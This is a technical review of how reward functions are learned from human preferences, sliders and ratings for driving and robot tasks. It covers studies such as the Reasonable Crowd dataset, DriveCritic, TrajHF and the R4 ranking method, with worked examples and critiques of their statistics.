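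In the earlier example, a labeller who chose B showed only that 0.4 times the distance weight minus 0.3 times the speed weight was above zero. A noiseless slider position would show that this difference equals a particular fraction of αδ. That narrows the possible weights from a whole region to a thin slice of it, and a few slices from different pairs can determine the weights. The program also has to estimate α, which uses up some of the extra information.

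Wilde and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the next pair of drives. One was information gain, averaged over all the slider's positions instead of two or three answers. The other, maximum regret, selects two plausible sets of weights whose best drives would be the worst substitutes for each other, and shows those two drives. This is meant to expose the worst mistake the program might still be making.

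### The driving test

For the simulated test, Wilde and colleagues added six features to the highway simulator, bringing the total to ten. These included smoothness, distance travelled and the car's final lane. They created 284 simulated labellers by combining each of 71 sets of true weights with each of four values of α, from 0.25 to 1. Each labeller answered 20 questions about pairs of drives from a set of 200, with the noise σ set to 0.1.

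Two measures showed how well the program had learned. Alignment compares the directions of the learned and true weights, and is 1 when they match. Relative reward is the value to the labeller of the drive that scores highest under the learned weights, as a share of the value of the best drive available.

| Questions and format, pairs chosen by information gain | Alignment | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|
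| 10 answers, three options | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 10 answers, slider | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 20 answers, three options | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 20 answers, slider | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Ten slider answers therefore did about as well as 20 three-option answers. These figures come from the paper's table of results, while its main text gives slightly lower alignments after 20 questions, 0.77 and 0.86. The slider also did better when the program chose pairs by maximum regret or at random.

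The resulting drives improved much less than the weights did. With 20 answers to three-option questions, the program already found a drive that scored 98% as high as the best one. Slightly wrong weights often lead to the same drive, so a more exact reward may matter little on a simple road and more in situations the training didn't cover.

The simulated labellers also placed the slider exactly as the program assumed they would, apart from random noise. When Wilde and colleagues raised the noise level σ to 0.3, all methods did worse, but the slider kept an advantage. Its advantage was smaller in the original four-feature simulator, where there was less to learn.

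### Two studies with people

The human studies used a robot that serves drinks. Online participants compared videos of 120 possible trajectories, which differed in the drink, the speed, the height of the arm's path, the direction of a pan handle and whether the drink passed over the pan. Participants wrote down their preferences on each factor beforehand to help them stay consistent. They gave ten answers for each method and then ten more slider answers as a test.

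| Study and method | Fit to test answers (log-likelihood) | Rating of the final trajectory, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 people: slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 18 people: slider, random pairs | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 people: three options, random pairs | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 14 people: slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| 14 people: three options, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

The log-likelihood measures how well the learned reward predicted the test answers, and higher (closer to zero) is better. The slider beat the three options in both studies (p < 0.001). This might have been because the test used sliders, so Wilde and colleagues ran another test on the first study's data with three answers of each type. The slider still did better (p < 0.05).

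These scores show which method predicted better, not whether either predicted well. If they are natural logarithms of the probabilities of the slider's 21 positions, as the model suggests, giving every position equal probability would score about −30.4 for ten answers. The best slider results are barely above that, and the three-option results are far below it. A normal distribution gives very low probability to answers far from the predicted one, so a few surprising answers can lower a score sharply. Wilde and colleagues say the noise model may be inaccurate.

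Participants did not clearly prefer the trajectories learned from the slider. They rated these trajectories slightly lower than those learned from the three options when pairs were chosen at random, and slightly higher when pairs were chosen by information gain, but neither difference was statistically significant. All the average ratings were between 3.6 and 4.5, so ten questions may have been enough for this task with either format.

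Participants also found the slider harder to use. They rated its ease of use at 3.8 in the first study and 3.6 in the second, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for the three options. They did not find the slider more expressive either. It scored 3.8 in the first study, against 4.1 for the three options, and both formats scored 4.3 in the second.

### When the extra positions carry information

A slider with 21 positions could carry up to 4.4 bits, but only if people place it exactly. Wilde and colleagues' noise model can be used to calculate how much of that information remains when they don't. The following figures assume that, without noise, the positions would be spread evenly along the slider.

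| Answer format | Noise σ = 0.1 (main driving simulation) | Noise σ = 0.35 (value used for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.9 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Three options | 1.2 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Slider with 21 positions | 2.3 bits | 0.9 bits |

When answers contain little noise, a slider answer gives almost twice as much information as a choice among three options. At the noise level used to simulate people, it gives only about a third more, and that advantage would disappear if slider questions took a third longer to answer. At that level, two answers to the same pair would typically differ by about 0.5, or five slider steps.

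The value of 0.35 is rough. Wilde and colleagues chose it because it best predicted the answers of three pilot participants, and it reflects both inconsistency in people's answers and everything the model gets wrong about them. Someone who cared about a feature missing from the model would look noisy even if their answers were consistent.

Differences between labellers do less harm than noise if each labeller is consistent. If one person uses the whole slider and another stays near the middle, the program can estimate a separate α for each. With a single α for everyone, it would treat the second person's cautious use of the slider as a sign of weak preferences. Wilde and colleagues didn't have to combine different people's slider positions because they learned a separate reward for each participant. Even a separate α can't correct for someone who tends to favour the left-hand video, or whose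 slider movements get larger as the session goes on.

If labellers use only the ends of the slider, each answer gives at most 1 bit of information, as in a two-way choice. Wilde and colleagues prove that, for the same pairs and without noise, the slider's worst-case error is never larger than that of a choice. An answer at the end can be more informative than a choice because it implies that the gap is at least αδ, rather than just above zero. But the proof assumes that people use the ends only for gaps of at least that size. If someone drags the slider to the end for every slight preference, their α is close to zero, and the program has to estimate it correctly. The simulations did not test values below 0.25. If the program's estimate is too high, it will treat slight preferences as strong ones and learn the wrong weights.

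Recent robotics work has developed parts of this approach separately. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), labellers name the qualities on which two trajectories differ, such as speed or safety, and choose the better trajectory on each. Each label is still a two-way choice, but one comparison can produce several labels, and labellers don't have to decide whether a faster trajectory is better overall than a safer one.

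*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) keeps the slider but uses it to score single robot actions. During training, a second bar shows the ideal score beside the trainee's own, so people can learn how far to move the slider. This could reduce differences in how labellers use the slider, but it requires a known right answer, and there isn't one when people are asked which driving style they prefer.

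## Side-by-side driving videos: the Reasonable Crowd dataset

The highway-simulator studies learned a separate reward for each person, on a road with two cars. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) pooled the choices of 65 people on much more varied traffic. The researchers, at the driverless-car company Motional, wanted to know how well a short list of written driving rules could reproduce people's idea of reasonable driving. They also published the choices, because no public dataset of this kind existed.

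### Collecting the choices

The dataset has 92 traffic scenarios. Each scenario fixes the map and the movements of all other road users, and the simulated car drives through it in several ways. This gave 576 drives, about six per scenario. The car broke an average of four of the 14 rules per drive, and it broke none in only about 4% of drives.

The scenes are still simpler than real city driving. The weather is always sunny, and there are only two maps, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Other road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does, so a driver behind won't slow down if the car brakes.

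Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They made 40,560 choices on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair and 624 per person. "Reasonable" can cover safety, traffic law and courtesy, so the workers had to decide for themselves how much each one mattered.

To take part, workers needed more than 3,000 approved tasks on the site and an approval rating of at least 97%. They also needed more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, which Helou and colleagues checked with a questionnaire about travel habits. Workers then had to pass a test of pairs that were easy to compare.

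The test should have kept out people who click at random, which Brown and colleagues suspected some of their own crowd workers of doing. But it also selects people who give the answers the designers expect, which can raise agreement without making anyone more careful. Measuring the effect of the screening would require unscreened workers to judge the same pairs.

### How often the labellers agreed

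For each pair, Helou and colleagues measured agreement as

$$a=\frac{|n_1-n_2|}{n_1+n_2}$$

where n₁ people chose the first drive and n₂ chose the second. An even split gives 0 and a unanimous vote gives 1. If 10 of 14 people choose the same drive, a is (10 − 4)/14, or 0.43.

| Agreement (a) | Votes for the more popular drive | Number of pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% | 180 | 11% |
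| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 60% to 70% | 146 | 9% |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 70% to 80% | 325 | 19% |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 80% to 90% | 268 | 16% |
| Above 0.8, up to 1 | 90% to 100% | 763 | 45% |

Unlike Cohen's kappa, this measure doesn't subtract the agreement expected by chance. If 14 people chose by tossing coins, *a* would still average 0.21. But coin tosses would put 58% of pairs in the lowest band and only 0.2% in the highest, so the labellers were clearly responding to the driving. If the middle of each band is typical, two labellers picked at random would agree on roughly three pairs in four.

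A close vote can mean that everyone found the pair hard, or that half the labellers firmly prefer cautious driving and half don't. Helou and colleagues collected many votes per pair with both possibilities in mind, and they say there is no objectively best way to drive. Asking the same people again would help to distinguish these two explanations, since people with firm opinions would tend to repeat their choices.

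### Turning votes into labels

Helou and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each drive a score. They treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the "more reasonable" one.

Labelling pairs by their Bradley–Terry order can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose 14 people compare each pair among drives A, B and C. B beats A by 8 votes to 6 and beats C by 8 to 6, while A beats C by 12 to 2. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry order follows the total number of votes won, which is 18 for A, 16 for B and 8 for C. The label therefore favours A over B, although most people chose B over A. The votes involving C have corrected the result if B's win over A was a fluke, but the label is wrong if people had a good reason to prefer B to A that didn't apply to C.

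The labellers never compared drives from different scenarios, so scores can't be compared between scenarios. In the final labels, a pair that split the labellers almost evenly counts as much as a unanimous one.

### The rulebook and its competitors

The 14 rules include avoiding collisions, keeping clear of pedestrians and staying in lane. Each rule has a violation score, which is zero if the car obeys the rule and rises with how serious the violation is. The score for speeding, for example, could depend on how far the car exceeds the limit and for how long.

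One way to decide between two drives is with a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority. Experts wrote this one without seeing the labellers' choices. The comparison uses the highest-priority rule that each drive breaks, and the drive whose broken rule has the lower priority wins. If both drives break the same top rule, the one with the smaller violation score wins. A car that leaves its lane, however badly, therefore beats a car that hits someone.

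The rulebook doesn't rank some rules against each other, such as those against passing too close to a vehicle on the left and on the right. As a result, it didn't rank the two drives in 118 pairs, or 7%. In one of these pairs, 11 of 14 labellers chose the same drive, so people may have a clear preference even when the rulebook doesn't rank the drives. Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions learned from the data, to choose between the drives in these pairs.

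They compared this combination with models that learned entirely from the labels. Each model received the differences between two drives' violation scores and predicted which drive was more reasonable. Logistic regression is in effect the Bradley–Terry method with a weighted sum as the reward, as in the highway simulator, but with rule violations as the features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, can capture more complicated patterns. But it only compares pairs, so it doesn't directly give each drive the number that a learning system needs as its reward.

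The models were tested on scenarios that they had not trained on.

| Method | Labels reproduced | Labellers who did better | Accuracy on pairs with a up to 0.2 | Accuracy on pairs with a above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 61% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 71% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook plus small decision tree | 78.4% | 76% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% | 77% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

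The median labeller agreed with 84.1% of the labels, slightly more than any of these methods. This figure is slightly inflated because the labellers' own votes helped set the labels. The rulebook was correct on 78.9% of the pairs it could decide by itself. Although it was not trained on the choices, it was about as accurate as logistic regression and the decision tree, whose accuracies varied by around three percentage points between test runs.

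High accuracy is unrealistic in the lowest band, where a few different votes would have reversed many of the labels. Mistakes in the highest band are more informative because nearly everyone chose the same drive. The random forest got about 51 of that band's 763 pairs wrong, and the rulebook with its decision tree got about 101 wrong.

### Small violations of important rules

Some of the rulebook's mistakes came from badly set rules. In one pair, a car changed lanes to leave more room for a pedestrian who wasn't on the road. The rulebook ranked this car higher, but all 14 labellers preferred the car that stayed in its lane. In another pair, the rule on clearance from pedestrians in the road gave the slower car a worse score, although 33 of 34 labellers preferred it. Helou and colleagues concluded that the rule for pedestrians off the road might require too much space, and that the rule for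 pedestrians in the road should take more account of speed. They also found that the rulebook needed rules about comfort and about giving way at crossings.

The strict order of priority causes another problem, which changing the individual rules wouldn't solve. In one pair of videos, the first car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 labellers preferred the second car, but the first ranked higher under the rulebook. This is because driving on the correct side has a higher priority than leaving enough room on the right, and even a tiny violation of a higher-priority rule outweighs a large violation of a lower one.

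Helou and colleagues suggest learning a threshold from the data and ignoring violations below it. That would fix this pair, but the strict order would still apply to any violation above the threshold.

Writing the order by hand also gets harder as the list of rules grows, because n rules have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise relations to settle. That is 91 relations for the 14 rules here and 435 for 30 rules, whereas logistic regression needs only one weight per rule.

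### Hitting a pedestrian or hitting a vehicle

Weights avoid the problem with small violations, because each one adds only a small penalty. But they also let several minor violations outweigh a serious one. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one drive and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 labellers, 29 preferred the drive in which the car hit the vehicle. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the drive with the pedestrian collision higher.

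Most of the labellers had chosen sensibly, so the failure was in the models. A weighted sum can fail in this way. Suppose it deducts 10 points for hitting a pedestrian, 8 for hitting a vehicle, and up to 4 for driving too close to other vehicles. A car that drives too close to other vehicles and then hits one can lose 12 points, so it scores worse than a car that only hits a pedestrian.

Standard training does little to prevent this because it weights every pair equally. About 14% of the pairs involved a collision, but collisions with pedestrians were rare. Each pair is only 0.06% of the dataset, so a model can get one of these wrong with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. Helou and colleagues mention giving collision pairs more weight in training, but leave open how best to combine learned models with the judgement of experts and regulators.

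The rulebook gets this pair right because its highest-priority rule is to avoid collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and only one of the drives breaks that rule. Helou and colleagues consider the rulebook arguably better than even the random forest on safety, despite its lower accuracy. The accuracy figures don't reflect this because they count a mistake about lane position the same as a mistake about running someone over.

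### What labellers can't see on video

The videos came from an old version of Motional's simulator and didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something. Some labellers may therefore have mistaken a collision for a near miss, and collecting more votes wouldn't correct that error.

Comfort and speed are also hard to judge from a simulation. Someone in the car would feel hard braking that a viewer might barely notice. A reward learned from these choices could undervalue smooth driving, even if the labellers would care about it a lot as passengers. Helou and colleagues recommend that future labellers comment on each choice, which could help identify when someone had missed a collision but not how the ride would have felt.

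### DriveCritic: pairs from real roads

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, replaced simulated traffic with scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. Each of their 5,730 pairs contains the human driver's trajectory and an alternative from a fixed library, both covering about four seconds. The aim was to find out where NAVSIM's rule-based score, called EPDMS, differs from human judgement. The score is

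$$\text{EPDMS}=\left(\prod_{m} s_m\right)\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The first part multiplies the scores for serious faults: causing a collision, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. A zero on any of these makes the whole score zero. The second part is a weighted average of other scores, such as progress, comfort and lane keeping. Like a rulebook, EPDMS treats serious faults strictly, but it allows trade-offs between lesser ones.

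The trained human drivers averaged only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1, partly because EPDMS penalised sensible behaviour. A car gets zero for lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even when passing a stopped vehicle. A driver who slows down for a good reason can also get a lower progress score.

Song and colleagues built their dataset around these two problems. In 3,289 pairs, one trajectory stays in its lane and the other leaves it but makes more progress. In the other 2,441, the human driver's trajectory makes less progress than the alternative, and both have perfect scores on everything else. They asked for choices instead of scores because there is no widely accepted rubric for grading such trade-offs, and they object to Waymo's 0-to-10 scores on similar grounds.

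One author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, refining a written guideline as he went and then checking the labels against it. He preferred the human driver in 608 of 663 lane-keeping pairs (91.7%) and in 304 of 503 progress pairs (60.4%). Using one labeller avoids disagreement between people, but the labels don't measure how many others would make the same choices.

He also discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, which tends to make a dataset easier. In the Reasonable Crowd data, leaving out the 180 most evenly split pairs would raise the random forest's accuracy from 82.3% to about 85%.

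Song and colleagues labeled the 4,564 training pairs without having people judge each one. They assumed that the human driver was better in the lane-keeping pairs, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label the progress pairs, with instructions based on the guideline. GPT-5 matched 82% of the labels on the progress pairs in the test set. If the training pairs are similar, about 12% of all the training labels are wrong.

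They then trained a smaller model whose inputs are camera images, a map with the two trajectories, and the scores for progress and lane keeping. It matched 76.0% of the test labels, compared with 64.8% for a simpler image classifier trained on the same dataset, 55.2% for GPT-5 without the detailed labelling instructions, and 41.4% for EPDMS. The EPDMS result is worse than guessing because the dataset concentrates on cases that EPDMS tends to get wrong, so it doesn't show how often the score is wrong in ordinary traffic.

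The trained model's result also needs comparing with a rule that always chooses the human trajectory, which would match 912 of the 1,166 test labels (78.2%). The model can't apply this rule directly because its input doesn't identify the human trajectory. But in the lane-keeping pairs, the training labels always favour the human trajectory, so the model may partly learn to recognise human trajectories instead of learning which trajectory is better.

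Song and colleagues also swapped the order of the two trajectories and asked the model again. It made the same choice 81.8% of the time, so its preference depended on the order for nearly one pair in five. Its overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 76.0% to 76.5%, even though many individual answers did. They suggest using the model to help train driving systems, but they tested it only as a judge.

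### TrajHF: driving-style tags

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a driving model with their data. Their paper, *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (since renamed *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), introduces the TrajHF method. Its training labels are style tags, such as "aggressive", rather than choices between trajectories.

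Labelling the style of every drive by hand was inefficient, so Li and colleagues started from takeovers, when a human driver took control. They sorted these into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find other situations in which driving style matters. An automatic process then searched for the frames where the car begins an important action, and people checked a random sample. The dataset of aggressive driving contains 4,489 clips with 78,041 frames, with 3,835 of the clips used for training.

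For each scene, the model generates eight trajectories, and each receives a reward for staying close to the recorded aggressive drive:

$$R=-0.5\,D_{\text{average}}-0.5\,D_{\text{final}}$$

The first D measures the average difference in position along the trajectory, and the second measures the difference at the end. Training favours the trajectories with above-average rewards in each group of eight. The paper's formal problem statement refers to trajectories ranked by people, but this reward doesn't use rankings. The reward treats the recorded drive as the best possible answer, so a trajectory that ends two metres ahead of the recorded one can lose as much reward as one that ends two metres behind it. The method is therefore closer to copying selected demonstrations than to learning from comparisons.

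Li and colleagues used people's choices only to test the results. Five professional annotators compared trajectories in 199 clips without knowing which model had produced them. They chose the trajectory that better fitted the requested style or called it a tie. The model trained with the reward was rated better than or equal to the original in 75.2% of comparisons, compared with 65.3% for a model trained on the same data by ordinary imitation.

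This measure counts ties in favour of both models, so the new model's 75.2% includes ties as well as wins. Annotators preferred the original in the other 24.8% of comparisons. The researchers had also picked clips in which the original model departed noticeably from the requested style, which made improvement easier. Because the question was about style, the answers don't show whether anyone would rather ride in the more aggressive car.

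Li and colleagues used human judges because distance from the recorded drive is a poor measure of style. A trajectory that overtakes a cyclist faster than the human driver did can be farther from the recording than one that doesn't overtake. But the training reward also measures distance from the recording, so it has the same weakness.

Style tags also put different drivers into the same few groups. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) argues that labels such as "aggressive", "normal" and "conservative" are too coarse, because a person's driving varies continuously across situations. *Drive My Way* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) instead learns a numerical description of each driver from their recorded driving. People in its user studies could recognise the resulting behaviour as a particular driver's style.

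## Clips rated one at a time: reward learning from scores and rating classes

In most of the experiments so far, labellers compared drives with one another. Labellers can also judge one clip at a time, by giving it a number or putting it in a class such as "good", and several methods learn a reward from these ratings. Tests of these methods used simulated robots, a spoken booking service and routes across a satellite image, but no driving task, so it is unclear how well the methods would work with ratings of drives.

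### A score as a noisy return

The simplest method assumes that a labeller's score is the return of the trajectory plus some error. Two papers analysed it in 2016: *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), and *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, by Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016). In both, the reward is a weighted sum of features, so the score is

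$$v=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,w\cdot\phi(s_t)+\eta$$

Here φ(s_t) holds the features of the state at time t, w holds the weights to be learned, and η is the labeller's error. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later moments count for less. Linear regression then finds the weights whose predictions best fit the scores. Suppose, ignoring discounting and error, that a drive with 3 km of progress and no harsh stops scores 6, and a drive with 4 km and two harsh stops scores 4. Each kilometre must then add 2 points, and each harsh stop must subtract 2.

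This treats a score as a sum, so a drive that is twice as long and equally good should score about twice as much. Someone giving marks out of 10 may instead judge the drive's average quality or its worst moment. Discounting adds another problem. With γ = 0.9, which El Asri and colleagues used in their simulations, a crash 50 steps into a drive has about 0.5% of the effect of a crash at the start.

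The method also assumes that the improvement from a score of 3 to 4 is as large as the one from 8 to 9. The analysis by El Asri and colleagues assumes that the labeller's errors average out to zero. A labeller who always scores a point too low breaks that assumption, and because the formula has no constant term to correct for this, the error distorts the feature weights.

Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method with a simulated scorer on a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares, where road was worth 10 and trees −10. After the scorer had rated 30 random routes, the learned reward produced routes that averaged more than 80% of the best possible value, even when scores had only five levels. With random errors of up to 100% in each score, nine routes were enough for almost 80%. They proved that the learned behaviour falls short of the best by at most 2(δ + ε), where δ is the labeller's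 largest error and ε is the largest gap between a score and the regression's prediction. If δ is 1 point and ε is 0.5, the shortfall is at most 3 points. This form of the guarantee holds only if the features of both the best behaviour and the learned behaviour are mixtures of the features of scored trajectories. Since the return is a weighted sum of those features, the labeller must already have scored a trajectory at least as good as the best behaviour.

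Only the booking service test used scores from real people. Users had rated 1,734 conversations from 1 to 10, and El Asri and colleagues trained a model on these ratings to score simulated conversations. The system that learned from 1,500 simulated conversations reached a predicted score of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a handwritten system, and needed 4.8 turns per conversation instead of 6.5. But it scored lower on task completion, which measures how well the appointment suited both sides, at 0.79 compared with 0.88.

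### Classes instead of numbers

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked people to assign each clip to one of several ordered classes, such as bad, neutral and good. The program has to estimate which returns each class covers.

It first rescales the predicted returns of the rated clips so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then sets the class boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the labeller put in it. If a labeller calls 5 of 20 clips bad, 9 neutral and 6 good, the first boundary lies halfway between the fifth and sixth lowest returns, and the second lies halfway between the 14th and 15th. If a strict labeller calls most clips bad, the "bad" range covers most of the clips.

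The model gives the probability of class i as

$$Q(i)=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde R-B_i)(\tilde R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R-B_j)(\tilde R-B_{j+1})}}$$

where R̃ is the clip's rescaled return, Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries of the class, and a larger k assumes a more consistent labeller. The loss for each clip is −log Q for the class that the labeller chose. With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.6 and a k of 30, a clip at 0.5 has a 2% chance of the label "bad", 87% of "neutral" and 11% of "good". The loss is 0.14 if the labeller chose neutral and 2.24 if the labeller chose good.

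The loss also depends on where a clip falls within its class. Under the formula, an inner class is most probable at its middle and an outer class at its end of the scale, although White and colleagues describe every class as most probable at its middle. In the example, the chance of "bad" is 94% for a clip at 0.15 and over 99% for a clip at 0. Training therefore draws neutral clips together and moves bad and good ones towards the ends of the scale, even if the labeller saw large differences among the bad drives.

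In the user study, twenty people each trained one simulated robot twice, once with ratings and once with pairwise preferences, for 30 minutes each and in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds. There were only two rating classes, so a rating carried at most 1 bit, the same as a pairwise preference.

Participants gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 preferences a minute. Ratings were faster because each one needs one clip instead of two. Participants watched clips slightly faster when giving preferences, at 17.4 clips a minute.

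The resulting robots differed less clearly. For Cheetah, a running robot, the two formats did about equally well across seven participants, though one person's ratings produced a robot that ran very badly. When White and colleagues kept only the three best participants, ratings did better on both Cheetah and Swimmer, a swimming robot, but this is weak evidence because the participants were selected by their results. Participants found ratings less demanding and less frustrating, but liked the two formats equally.

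### Softer labels for close scores

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) kept numeric scores, from 0 to 10, in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*. They converted the scores into pairs and trained with the Bradley–Terry model, but made the labels less certain when two scores were close. Instead of 1, the clip with the higher score gets the label

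$$\tilde y=1-\frac{1}{2\,(|s_1-s_2|+2)^2}$$

Scores of 9 and 8 give a label of 0.944, and the loss is lowest when the two returns differ by 2.8. Scores of 9 and 2 give a label of 0.994, and the loss is lowest when the returns differ by 5.1. A seven-point gap between scores therefore favors a larger gap between returns than a one-point gap does, but less than twice as large.

The softening is mild. Liu and colleagues write that the label approaches 0.5 for similar scores, but with their setting it never falls below 0.875 when the scores differ.

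They tested the method by adding random errors to a simulated labeller's scores. With a typical error of about 0.6 points, the adaptive labels beat both hard labels and labels with a fixed amount of softening on two robot tasks. With an error of about 0.9 points, they still gave the best results for a robot arm learning to press a button, but were no better than hard labels for a running robot. The method matched or beat a preference-based method that received more than three times as many labels. But each score covered 300 time steps, while each comparison covered two clips of 50 steps. A person would therefore have to watch about as much video for either method.

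In a small test with real people on the button task, about 300 scores were enough to train a good robot. The paper reports two participants in one place and four in another.

### Ratings as an order

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, by Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), introduces a method called R4, which uses only the order of the classes. R4 takes one clip from each class at random, predicts the return of each, and ranks the clips by those returns. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its class:

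$$L=\frac{(\hat R_0-c_0)^2+(\hat R_1-c_1)^2+\dots+(\hat R_{n-1}-c_{n-1})^2}{n}$$

Both the rank R̂ and the class c run from 0 (worst) to n − 1 (best).

Ordinary ranks would make training difficult because they change only when one clip's return passes another's. A small adjustment to the reward therefore usually leaves the loss unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. R4 instead uses differentiable sorting, which produces "soft" ranks that change gradually as two returns approach and pass each other.

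Suppose the reward function initially gives the bad clip a higher return than the neutral one. With the sorting strength set to 1, as in the paper's main experiments, training might go as follows.

| Stage | Returns (bad, neutral, good) | Soft ranks | R4's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0, 0.6, 3.0 | 0.7, 0.3, 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Later | 0.5, 0.9, 3.0 | 0.3, 0.7, 2.0 | 0.06 |
| End | 0.5, 1.5, 3.0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |

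The loss is zero whenever the returns are in the right order and at least 1 apart, even if the gaps between them are unequal.

Fitting the numbers 1, 2 and 3 directly would require the two gaps between them to be equal, which can lead to bad driving decisions. Suppose the bad drive crashes, the neutral one brakes harshly and the good one is smooth, and the labeller would value them at −50, 8 and 10. A reward function that fits 1, 2 and 3 gives avoiding the crash no more weight than avoiding the harsh braking. If the car must choose between certain harsh braking and a smooth manoeuvre with a 10% risk of crashing, the manoeuvre has an expected return of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 2 for braking. The car therefore chooses the manoeuvre, although under the labeller's own values it is worth only 4 and braking is worth 8.

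R4's loss is zero for −50, 8 and 10, and also for 1, 2 and 3. R4 doesn't assume that the steps between ratings are equal, but it also doesn't learn how large they are, because a rating of "bad" doesn't include that information. A slider between two clips at least lets raters indicate the size of the difference.

### What the theory guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest R4 loss are exactly those that give every clip in a higher class a higher return than every clip in a lower class. These always include the labeller's true reward function. The loss used by White and colleagues can exclude the true reward function, because that loss also favours particular returns within a class.

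The proof assumes that the labeller makes no mistakes, that the program can represent the labeller's reward function, and that the soft ranks equal the true ones. A second proof allows small errors in the soft ranks, up to about 0.45 with three classes. Neither proof shows which of the many suitable reward functions training will find, or how that function will score clips unlike those already rated. In the crash example, both the dangerous reward function and the safe one are suitable.

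For labellers who make mistakes, the paper gives a simpler analysis that ignores how R4 selects its clips. The loss is lowest when each clip's rank equals the average rating it would get. R4 can therefore recover the right order even from many wrong ratings, as long as better clips still get higher ratings on average.

Averaging the ratings again treats the classes as equally spaced. With bad, neutral and good numbered 0, 1 and 2, a drive that labellers call bad half the time and good half the time has an average of 1, the same as a drive they always call neutral. The two drives tie only because neutral's number is halfway between the other two.

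### Results with simulated ratings

In the offline experiments, R4 learned from a fixed set of trajectories that a program had rated according to their true return. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the earlier rating method over five runs.

| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, White and colleagues' method | p for final return | p for performance over the whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
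| Reacher (robot arm) | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah (runner) | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 was better on every measure, and on each task at least one of the two differences was significant at the 0.05 level. The paper's text reports p < 0.03 on all three tasks, but its figures for Reacher don't support that.

In the online experiments, the program collected new ratings as the robot learned. These experiments compared R4 with the earlier rating method and three preference methods on six tasks. According to the text, R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three tasks and ended with higher returns on four tasks. At the paper's significance threshold of 0.0125, the detailed results support the claim about speed on only one task, Humanoid-stand.

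The claim about final returns also looks too strong. The reported p-values are consistent with about 50 samples per method, but there were only five runs, so the calculation probably treated several results from the same run as independent. If each run counts once, R4 significantly beats all four competing methods only on Humanoid-stand for final returns too.

The comparison with preference methods also favours R4 because, on one walking task, the simulated labeller sorted clips more finely than a person could without error. It began with 16 classes and never made a mistake, so each rating could carry up to 4 bits of information, while each choice carried at most 1.

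Kharyal and colleagues tested errors separately on the pendulum by moving some of the clips up or down one class at random. R4 with 80% of the clips moved did about as well as the earlier method with 10% moved. R4 should handle this kind of error best, because errors that are equally likely in both directions largely cancel out in the average.

### Eight people, four to twelve classes

The user study had eight participants, seven of whom worked in computing. Seven rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of Hopper, the one-legged robot. Before they began, they read guidance on how to rank behaviours by quality and then practised. For Hopper, falling immediately was worst, a single hop was better, and several hops in a row were best.

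Participants chose their own number of classes, could add a lower class if a worse clip appeared, and could skip a clip. They used between 4 and 12 classes, sometimes with only one clip in a class, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal and colleagues regard these differences as a sign that people have preferences the true return doesn't capture, but they could equally come from inconsistent rating.

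Each reward function was trained on one person's ratings, so the program never had to reconcile different people's rating scales. With 100 ratings per person, R4 averaged −27.7 on Reacher, compared with −44.6 for the earlier method (p = 0.005), and 1,410 on Hopper, compared with 724 (p = 0.006). These results are the best evidence for R4 because the ratings came from people and the differences were large. But the earlier method is based on the assumption that clips in the same class have similar returns, so it may perform particularly badly when some classes are rare or the rating scale is uneven.

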